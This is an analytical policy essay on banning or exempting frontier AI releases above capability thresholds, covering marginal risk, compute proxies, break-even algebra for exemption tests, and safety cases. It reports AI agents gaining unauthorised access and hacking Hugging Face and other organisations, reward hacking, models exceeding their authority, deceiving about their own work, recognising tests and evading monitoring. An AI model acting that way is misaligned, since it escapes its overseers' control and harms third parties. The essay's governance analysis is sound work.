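A developer of open weights could still argue that its release would add little danger, for example because people can already download an equally capable model. Koessler and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk, and warn that it is unclear what baseline to measure it against. If developers may count the models they expect rivals to release, each can justify a reckless release by pointing to the ones it expects from others. An official who accepted the argument for one model would also find it hard to refuse the next model of equal capability, so one mistaken approval could let any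 developer release models that capable.

The developer might instead argue that defenders are ready. It could host the model for a while, let security teams use it to find flaws, and publish the weights once they had repaired them. This might work if the model found only a fixed list of flaws, like those in the Firefox test, but not if it kept finding new ones. Users can also make a model more effective without changing its weights. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents performed 4.3 times better than a single agent on a test of finding security flaws. Because the release can't be reversed, an official would have to allow for future improvements before approving it.

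Both arguments are about conditions outside the company, so good safety practice alone could hardly ever justify exempting open weights above the threshold. An exemption based on the remaining risk could cover them in principle, but it would depend mostly on what rivals had released and how well defenders had prepared.

### When the danger comes from the model

Identity checks on customers do little to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control. That danger depends on what the model can do and how it tends to behave. METR thinks current models' limited capability does more than their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) to prevent catastrophic loss of control, but expects alignment to matter more as models become more capable.

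A more capable model can behave better than a less capable one. After its agents' attack in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and the more capable Astra never did. A capability threshold might therefore ban the better-behaved model and allow the other.

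This is a developer's test of its own products, and supporters of an absolute ban have a good answer to it. METR warns that future models with fewer signs of misbehaviour might have learned to evade detection, in which case good behaviour in a test would prove little. A model's capability sets an upper limit on the harm it could do if everyone has misjudged its behaviour. For a system that might disempower humanity, that worst case may matter more than an estimate of how it is likely to behave.

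### Compute and other proxies that drift

Training compute is a rougher proxy for danger than capability is, and it can become less accurate over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that better algorithms are gradually reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

Developers can also raise capability after the main training run. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so its capability depends partly on the computing power available when somebody uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

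People can also disagree about how to count training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. If a model kept learning after release, it would also be unclear when its training ended. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that such ambiguities create loopholes.

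*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when a legal proxy stops serving its purpose. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to stop hostile countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became so fast that the government raised this threshold six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer kept computing power from anyone. The government did not replace it until 2006.

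A compute threshold for AI could become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train ordinary models above the threshold, while better methods let some developers build dangerous ones below it. Officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so they could not lower it to cover those dangerous models. Capability thresholds can also become outdated, because a fixed skill becomes less dangerous as defenders learn to counter it.

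### In defence of a crude line

Despite this history, the article defends some simple proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to "drive safely". A simple rule also leaves officials fewer decisions to get wrong. An official who judges each model separately may misread a test, accept an overconfident risk estimate or give in to pressure. A ban that misclassifies many models could therefore still do better than a system of exemptions, if the officials granting them would make even more mistakes.

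Governments can also update a threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply. In October 2023 the department announced a rule against the modified chips, and the rule took effect in less than a week. The article recommends powers to update quickly, regular reviews, and a statement of purpose in the law, so that courts can interpret the proxy in light of its aim. But Nvidia had been able to sell the modified chips in China in the meantime, and a correction like this would come too late for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

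Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, regardless of how they train their models. They concede that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better than compute as a trigger. Their approach suits duties such as audits and safety frameworks but is a poor fit for a release ban, because a company's spending is almost no guide to whether a particular product is dangerous.

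Many defenders of compute thresholds also oppose using them to decide which models may be released. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, treats them only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls it "foolish" to let compute alone determine whether a developer may deploy a model.

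Legislators could also make a capability ban less crude without giving officials much more to judge. They could ban all open releases above the threshold, but let developers apply for an exemption if they keep the model on their own servers. Officials can easily check whether a company has published the weights, and would have to assess its safeguards only if it has not.

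## How strong the evidence must be for an exemption to pay

Officials who can grant exemptions will sometimes approve a dangerous model and sometimes refuse a safe one. An exemption improves on a flat ban only if the benefits of the safe models it lets through outweigh the harm from the dangerous ones. Simple algebra shows how accurate the test for granting exemptions must be to meet this condition.

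### The break-even ratio

Suppose a developer proposes to release a model above the capability threshold with certain safeguards. Let p be the chance that releasing it would be dangerous, B the benefit of releasing a safe model, and H the harm of releasing a dangerous one. A safe model passes the exemption test with probability s, and a dangerous one with probability d. The test is perfect if s = 1 and d = 0, and useless if s = d.

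Set the value of a flat ban at zero, since it permits no releases and so brings neither the benefit nor the harm. Free release is then worth

(1 − p)B − pH,

and an exemption is worth

(1 − p)sB − pdH.

The exemption beats the ban when (1 − p)sB is greater than pdH. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)dB gives

s/d > pH / ((1 − p)B).

The left side is how many times more likely a safe model is to pass than a dangerous one, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. The right side is the odds that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the ratio of harm to benefit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives an equivalent rule for a developer deciding whether to deploy a model after testing it.

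For illustration, the table uses assumed values of p = 0.05, B = 1 and s = 0.8. If B stands for $1 billion, then H = 10 is a $10 billion disaster and H = 1,000 is a $1 trillion one.

| Harm H | Chance d that a dangerous model passes | Value of free release | Value of exemption | Ratio s/d | Ratio needed to beat the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −49.05 | −1.74 | 16 | 53 |
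| 1,000 | 0.01 | −49.05 | 0.26 | 80 | 53 |

For the smaller disaster, a test that passes one dangerous model in five is good enough. Free release already beats the ban, and the exemption does better than free release because it gives up 0.19 of benefit to avoid 0.40 of harm. For the larger disaster, even a test that passes one dangerous model in twenty is too weak, because the exemption beats the ban only if d is below about 1.5 per cent.

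The ratio determines whether an exemption is better than a ban, but not by how much. A test with s = 0.08 and d = 0.001 also has a ratio of 80, but because it rejects 92 of every 100 safe models, the exemption is worth only 0.026 when H = 1,000.

To judge how informative a test is, an official needs to know how often it fails acceptable models as well as how often it catches unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, expert attackers can get harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models. If they also succeed against 10 per cent of acceptable models, an acceptable model is 9 times as likely as an unsafe one to survive the attack. If they succeed against 85 per cent, the ratio is only 1.5.

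### What the three positions assume

With the mediocre test (s = 0.8, d = 0.2), free release is the best policy when H is below 4.75, the exemption is best between 4.75 and 76, and the ban is best above 76. Three people who agree about the test and the chance of danger could therefore still support three different policies because they disagree about the size of the disaster.

Supporters of risk-based duties would add that the government can limit the damage after release. Suppose an emergency order would stop a dangerous hosted model after it had done a tenth of the harm, so that H falls from 10 to 1. Free release is then worth 0.90, more than the exemption's 0.75, even before subtracting the cost of running the exemption. The order can limit the harm this much only if someone notices the danger in time.

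People who favour an exemption accept that H may be large, but think developers and officials can make d small enough, at least for some hosted models. Supporters of an absolute ban doubt that anyone can do this, and they put H far higher because nobody could reverse the worst outcomes. At H = 1 million, the exemption is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 66,000 dangerous models passes. If H is unlimited, the ratio needed is too, so no test that ever passes a dangerous model is good enough.

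However, an unlimited H also removes the benefits from the calculation, so the best policy is whichever makes catastrophe least likely. A ban doesn't reduce that probability to zero, because somebody could steal a model or build one in secret. If an exemption made catastrophe less likely overall, perhaps by giving companies a reason to pay for safety research, the exemption would be the better policy. Supporters of an absolute ban therefore also need to show that it lowers the total probability of catastrophe more than the alternatives would.

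There is no agreed figure for p or H. At H = 1,000, the ratio needed is about 10 if p is 1 per cent, but 1,000 if p is 50 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists getting developers to apply consistent criteria for accepting risk as an unresolved problem. A legislature that wrote one exemption for the whole industry would have to settle on a common criterion, even if it never expressed that criterion as a number.

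### Errors that repeated testing cannot remove

Officials will not know d exactly, and a small doubt about the test can matter more than its measured error rate. Suppose they believe that d is 0.01, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the method is flawed and passes dangerous models as often as safe ones. The average value of d rises to about 0.018, and with H = 1,000 the exemption goes from a gain of 0.26 to a loss of about 0.14. Officials would have to be more than 99.3 per cent sure that the method worked for the exemption to produce a gain. This example does not show how well real tests perform. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

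More testing helps if the errors are independent. In Kaur's example, a safe model survives one attack campaign with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1. If a model must survive two independent campaigns, s becomes 0.81 and d becomes 0.01, which is good enough even for the trillion-dollar disaster. Kaur stresses that the second team must start from scratch and share nothing with the first. An attacker who sends a hundred requests, each based on the previous answer, has run only one campaign.

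But some dangerous models might recognise any test and behave well during it. If one dangerous model in fifty can do this, d cannot fall below 0.02, however many teams attack the model. With H = 1,000, the expected harm is then at least 1.0 and the expected benefit at most 0.95, so no amount of this kind of testing would make the exemption worthwhile. Kaur makes the related point that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that someone is testing it, combining many tests cannot reveal more than that strategy allows.

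Simpler overlaps, such as similar prompts, also weaken the evidence. If testers write 250 prompts as ten groups of 25 similar ones, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, then under Kaur's correction the 250 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 74 independent ones.

The same error may also affect several applicants. Suppose twenty developers apply with dangerous models and d is 0.01. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is about 18 per cent. If the errors all come from a single flaw in the test, there is a 1 per cent chance that all twenty pass, and otherwise none do. The expected number of dangerous approvals is 0.2 in both cases. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of control, a shared flaw is less dangerous than independent errors with the same d. For cyberattacks that society could handle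 one at a time, twenty at once might do far more than twenty times the damage. After the first accident, though, officials could suspend every hosted model that had passed the same test.

### How developers would respond

The calculation so far has treated p and d as fixed, but an exemption would affect both by changing what developers build and how they prepare for the test.

An exemption makes models above the threshold more valuable, so companies will build more of them. If each application has a positive expected value, more applications are good for the public. But the additional applicants may be less careful than the first ones, which would raise p. With H = 1,000, s = 0.8 and d = 0.01, doubling p from 5 to 10 per cent turns the gain of 0.26 into a loss of 0.28.

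Developers will also learn what it takes to pass the test. They might fix the underlying danger, which would lower p, or train the model to handle the particular situations that officials test, which would raise d. Doubling d from 1 to 2 per cent turns the same gain into a loss of 0.24. Officials can make it harder to train a model for the test by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, but developers then know less about what they have to prove.

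Repeated applications could weaken the evidence more. Suppose a developer can submit the same model ten times, and chance variation in the test makes each result independent. A dangerous model with a 1 per cent chance of passing each time has a 9.6 per cent chance of passing at least once. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once, but the ratio of its chance to the dangerous model's falls from 80 to about 10, below the 53 needed. An official should therefore count earlier failures against a new application unless the developer has changed the model or its safeguards.

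The applicant's resources also matter. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, analyse a regulator that can veto a product but knows less about it than the firm does. Before submitting the product, the firm can run experiments that everyone can observe. When experimentation is short, the regulator is more likely to approve a bad product from a firm with low experimentation costs, typically a larger one. Mistaken refusals should then be concentrated among smaller firms. When experimentation is long, both patterns reverse. The same exemption procedure could therefore have different values of s and d for a large AI company and a small one.

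The response can also help the public. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to a developer and applying costs $50 million. A developer that knows its model is dangerous and expects a 1 per cent chance of passing would not apply, because its expected gain before costs is only $10 million. A developer with a safe model and an 80 per cent chance of passing would apply. The cost of applying would therefore lower p among applicants. But it would not deter a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. With the mediocre test, it would not deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous either, because a 20 per cent chance of $1 billion is worth $200 million.

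### Defensive uses and releases abroad

Because the value of a ban is set at zero, B has to include everything the public loses when a safe model is kept off the market, including the damage from attacks that defenders could have used it to prevent. If these losses raise B from 1 to 4, the ratio needed for the trillion-dollar disaster falls from 53 to about 13. The test that passed one dangerous model in twenty has a ratio of 16, so it would then be good enough.

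General release might add less to defence than this suggests, because attackers get the model as well. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which an AI company chooses when each side gets a new model, and attackers and defenders then race to find software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for people to install it, whereas attackers need only a working exploit, which they can sometimes build by studying the patch. In the game, giving both sides the same model does not help defenders and can make them worse off. An embargo keeps both sides on the previous generation, and the best policy is to give the model to defenders first.

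For example, Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities before the model's public release. Their results for the game are less certain because a panel of language models estimated the two sides' capabilities. The defenders' advantage also depends on attackers staying a generation behind, and attackers could catch up if someone stole the model or a foreign developer released a comparable one. Still, a defenders-only exemption could have a high B and a much lower H than general release, so it could be worth granting on weaker evidence.

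A ban might also push releases to other countries. If a foreign company would release an equally dangerous model anyway, the domestic ban prevents less harm, which lowers H. But people at home might get the benefits of foreign models too, which lowers B. If H and B both fall by half, the ratio needed does not change. The ratio falls only if the harm crosses borders more easily than the benefits do, for example because criminals download a foreign model that hospitals are not allowed to use. An exemption could give careful developers a reason to stay, though the companies most likely to fail the test would still have the most reason to leave.

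### When to settle what the law requires

Someone also has to decide what counts as enough evidence, either in advance for every developer or separately for each application. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes this choice in economic terms. It defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, because people must work out what the law will require and an adjudicator must decide each case.

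Case-by-case decisions are therefore cheaper when few cases arise or the cases have little in common. Suppose officials could either write a detailed exemption test for $200 million and apply it for $1 million per model, or write a general requirement of acceptable safety for $20 million and judge each model for $10 million. With these figures, which are again assumptions, the two approaches cost the same at 20 models, so the detailed test is cheaper only if officials can use it more than 20 times before it becomes outdated. They might not be able to do so for frontier models, which are few and change quickly.

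Errors may matter more than the cost of judging a model, though. If B is $1 billion, the exemption is worth $260 million per application when d = 0.01 and loses $1.74 billion when d = 0.05. A $9 million difference in the cost of judging a model is small compared with these amounts, so officials should choose the more expensive procedure if it lowers d even slightly.

Kaplow also found that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. If exemptions are decided case by case, developers learn whether they qualify before release, but perhaps only after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. If they knew the requirements earlier, they could design the model and its safeguards to meet them, although this would also help anyone who wanted to train a model just to pass.

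He separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how complex that content is. A flat ban is a simple rule, but legislators could also write a complex one in advance, with different requirements for hosted models and open weights, or for vetted customers and the general public. Requirements that apply to almost every hosted model, such as protecting the weights from theft and checking the identity of customers who want dangerous functions, are good candidates for rules written in advance. It is much harder to write a fixed rule for deciding whether a new model might have a hidden dangerous capability, so officials would probably still have to judge that case by case.

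## What evidence of good safety practice can show

An official who decides exemptions case by case will receive a thick file from each developer, with policies, logs, test scores and perhaps an auditor's letter. Much of it may be evidence that the developer is careful, but a careful developer can still have a dangerous model. Before a release, it matters most that the remaining risk is low. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how strongly they support that claim, from weakest to strongest.

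| Kind of evidence | Bears on | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Care | The company has identified the danger and planned a response | Whether staff follow the plan, and whether it works |
| Records that staff followed the policies | Care | The company did what it promised | Whether that was enough |
| A clean incident history | Both, weakly | Nobody has noticed serious harm so far | Rare disasters and unnoticed failures |
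| Capability tests | Remaining risk, if the score is low | The model cannot do the dangerous thing | Almost everything, if the score is high |
| Tests of safeguards | Remaining risk | How much effort a skilled attacker needs | Better attackers, and methods that nobody has found yet |
| Outside examination | Whatever the examiners look at | The developer's evidence is accurate and its reasoning holds | Anything the examiners could not see |
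| A safety case | Remaining risk | All the evidence together justifies this release | Mistaken assumptions |

A court deciding whom to blame would rank the evidence differently. A company that cites its safety procedures as a defense to a criminal charge would rely mainly on its policies and records.

### Policies and records

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve AI companies. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also planned to update their policies, so a company may drop a promise within months of an official relying on it.

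Writing a respectable policy also takes little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template that any developer may copy. Its section on cyberattacks covers a model that succeeds half the time on offensive security problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced attack functions, monitor for criminal use, and make a "best-effort" attempt both to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter its output. METR warns that the measures in the template may not be sufficient.

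For chemical and biological weapons, the template also requires the developer to verify that experts cannot find a general way around the safeguards in thousands of hours of attacks. A developer can meet the cyber requirement by showing that it tried, without showing that its efforts worked.

Records show whether staff carried out the policy. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents the company was testing. Staff traced the activity and decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, agents in the company's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An official reading OpenAI's records on 28 June would have found that the alarm had worked and that staff had investigated it.

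### Why capability tests cannot support most exemptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways to argue that criminals will not misuse a model. An inability case relies on tests showing that the model lacks a dangerous skill. A control case relies on safeguards to prevent misuse even if the model has the skill.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), inability arguments, which are arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability, are relatively well established. There is much less scientific understanding of how to support the alternatives, such as arguing that safeguards control the model or that the model itself is trustworthy. This is a problem for exemptions from a capability-based ban, because a model that lacks the capability doesn't need one. The developers who do need an exemption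 mostly can't use the best-understood argument.

The company in the opening case is one of them, so its application depends on how well its safeguards work.

### What thousands of clean tests prove

Suppose testers send the company's model 3,000 harmful requests, and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

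(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If a model's millions of users send 10 million risky requests, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, and one harmful answer rarely amounts to an attack, but the test cannot rule out 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 10 million requests would take 30 million clean trials.

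Similar test requests weaken the bound. If the 3,000 requests came in 120 groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 880 independent requests under Kaur's correction. The bound would rise to 0.34 per cent, or 34,000 failures.

Even these figures understate the risk, because they hold only if real requests resemble the ones in the test. An attacker whose request fails can change it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from each failure, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the safeguards may fail almost every time they use it. If 1 per cent of the 10 million requests used such a method before the company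 stopped it, about 100,000 would get through.

Measuring an attacker's effort is therefore more useful than counting failures. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose paying skilled testers to get a set of harmful requests answered, and recording how many they get answered per hour. The developer then adds the time real attackers would lose to account bans, and compares the total with the time attackers would be willing to spend.

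But an expert campaign takes far longer than a single request, so testers will run fewer of them. If 30 independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is still about 10 per cent. This again assumes the real attackers are no better than the testers.

The same arithmetic applies to a record without incidents. No frontier model has been on sale for ten years, and even ten years without a disaster would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly chance of one at about 26 per cent, assuming that chance stayed constant.

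### Models that recognise tests

The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as after release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. This was a single run, and a model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But if awareness grows as training continues, good behaviour in the final tests may be weaker evidence than the same behaviour in earlier tests.

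Evaluation awareness matters more for some dangers than for others. Filters and identity checks work outside the model, so they do not depend on its cooperation. Clymer and colleagues also consider it unlikely that a model would have a motive to behave well in tests and then help criminals after release. But a model with aims of its own could have a reason to hide them from testers.

Developers try to detect hidden aims by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This works only if this reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI has said that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor.

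According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set level of capability, with the criteria for the first level focused on whether people can monitor the model. The proposal resembles a ban that developers can lift by proving safety, though OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce it.

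Monitoring can still be good evidence for a particular model. After the July attack, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, an attack that investigators already understand is easier to detect than a new one. A developer would also have to repeat the test for each new model, because the new model's reasoning might reveal less.

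### A safety case for the cyber-capable model

A safety case combines the pieces of evidence into one argument. Buhl and colleagues divide it into an objective, which defines "safe enough"; arguments that the system meets that objective; evidence for those arguments; and a scope, which states the conditions under which they hold. The developer must argue that the system is safe enough, and showing that it used the best available methods does not suffice. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

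A safety framework is a policy for a whole company. A developer can refer to it in a safety case for a particular system, but must also explain why following it keeps that system's risk acceptable.

The company in the opening case might make the following claim:

*For the next six months, offering this model through our own servers, with the listed safeguards, will add less than $200 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks.*

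The limit is only an illustration. To support the claim, the company would need at least five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers is the only serious new danger | Capability tests in other fields and tests of the model's own behaviour | Experts overlook a danger, or the model behaves better in tests than in use |
| Nobody can run the model except through the company's servers | Security tests and access logs | A thief or an employee copies the weights |
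| Getting past the safeguards costs most attackers more than it is worth | Timed attempts by expert testers and trials of the identity checks | Real attackers are more skilled or patient than the testers, or share a method that works |
| The company will notice a failure and correct it before serious damage occurs | Detection rates and response drills | Staff misjudge an alert, or the attack is faster than the correction |
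| The safeguards will stay in place | Records of changes and a legal duty to keep the safeguards | The company loosens the filters after customers complain about blocked work |

To put a number on the remaining risk, the company could use a simplified version of the model in Clymer and colleagues' paper:

U = a × D × (P₁ − P₀),

where U is the added harm per year, a is the number of attempted attacks, D is the damage from a successful one, P₀ is the chance of success without the model, and P₁ is the chance with the model and its safeguards. Suppose 50 groups a year attempt an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, and the model raises their chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The added harm is $100 million a year, half the limit. If a shared way around the safeguards raises P₁ to 2 per cent, the added harm is $950 million.

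The claim holds only if all five sub-claims do. If the sub-claims were independent and the official were 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five were true would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If one were false, the company would not have justified its claim, though the other safeguards might still prevent a disaster.

The fourth sub-claim is probably the hardest to support for a cyber-capable model. Clymer and colleagues mainly consider slower threats. Their attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. In their simulation, the risk exceeds the limit three months after the safeguards fail completely, so a developer that corrects failures within a month acts in time. They concede that this kind of safety case is difficult to justify when an attacker needs only a few answers from the model, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open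 question. A skilled criminal who already has access to part of a hospital network might need only a few answers to complete an attack in an afternoon.

The company could respond by narrowing its claim to a limited release for verified security teams, which would let fewer attackers use the attack functions.

### What reviewers find in safety cases

A safety case can look more rigorous than it is. Expert assessment is the only evidence for several sub-claims in Clymer and colleagues' example. They call their risk model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they work. They encourage AI developers to start writing safety cases, but advise decision-makers not to rely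 on them until the methods are more robust.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six outsiders examined the safety case for about one day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which describes their review, praises the clear argument and the decision to publish it, but reports serious gaps. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm or said whether the "AI model" included the tools and memory attached to it. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

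The reviewers also challenged a central premise, that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm from inside a company. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The people involved in both cases had privileged access and were not hiding anything, yet the ordinary checks failed.

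Finally, the reviewers asked how long the case would remain valid. It relied on the model being weak at certain skills, and the developer would be working to improve some of them because they also make a model more useful.

In engineering, a defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. A good safety case lists its defeaters, including any that remain unresolved. The example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes the possibility that an AI system acts faster than its overseers can respond, which its table of defeaters rates "High" and marks as acknowledged but unresolved. A case with unresolved defeaters can still succeed, but an official would have to decide which ones to accept. The official should probably be more concerned about a case that lists no unresolved defeaters.

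*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on tests just before release. It argues that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. Without similar evidence from the whole life of an AI system, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the company already wanted to do.

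OpenAI's July incident supports this criticism. Axios reports that in some training runs, models had received rewards after exploiting parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. OpenAI thinks this may have reinforced the behaviour behind the attack. An official who asked only for final test scores would not have learned about these rewards, but training records might have revealed them.

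Reviewers can also examine only what a developer lets them see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the alert of 27 June and warning signs that an internal team had seen in May. OpenAI disclosed these itself, but an official could not count on every developer to do so. Reviewers may also hold back criticism if the developer pays them and might hire them again.

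### The developers' record in 2026

OpenAI had detailed policies before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its Preparedness Framework dated from 2023, and on 28 May 2026 it published a further framework explaining how its practices met legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its agents had gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed such access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious it was. They made repairs and let the tests resume, and within days the agents were online again.

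The incident is a poor guide to the safety of OpenAI's public products because the company ran these tests without its reasoning monitors or the safeguards that protect its customers. In a later test, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT service. A company can therefore have good evidence that its hosted product is safe and still follow a dangerous practice internally.

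Anthropic's record also shows that a clean incident history can be weak evidence of safety. Its models broke into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, as early as April. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's incident became public, and it disclosed them on 30 July. An official who checked Anthropic's incident history in June would have seen none of them.

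Developers can also withdraw written promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a reason for the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on. But the condition makes the promise weakest under strong competition, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. An exemption granted in January because of the pledge would have lost part of its justification within weeks.

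By contrast, OpenAI decided in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Shelving a planned release is better evidence of care than a policy document, because the company had to give something up.

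It is harder to say how much this evidence shows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike a product that misreports its own work, so the company had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. OpenAI has also paused training since July, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. Neither decision shows what the company would do if only its safety team objected to a model that customers loved.

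The shelved model also shows the risk of relying on an earlier model's results. In OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authority, the original Astra never exceeded its own. Less than a month after Astra's release, its successor, the shelved model, did worse on the same kind of behaviour. An official might have cleared it under a shortcut that approved minor upgrades automatically.

### What an exemption should require

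An official should require evidence about the specific model and form of release. Test results for an earlier version, or for a version with different filters, can help in deciding what to test, but they should not replace new tests. Approval for a hosted service should not extend to open weights or to unrestricted use inside the company.

The exemption should also have an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for one year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts used with a model, and for a limited amount of further training. After that, the developer has to prepare a new case. A cyber-capable model may need a shorter period, because attackers' methods change quickly. But if the period is too short, officials will spend their time renewing exemptions and may start to approve them without much thought.

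Between renewals, the developer should have to report any failure of its safeguards, any significant change to them, and any serious misbehaviour by the same model in internal use. The time limit for reporting should start when anyone responsible for the system sees the warning sign. If it started only when senior managers understood the danger, OpenAI's time limit would have started weeks after the first signs in May.

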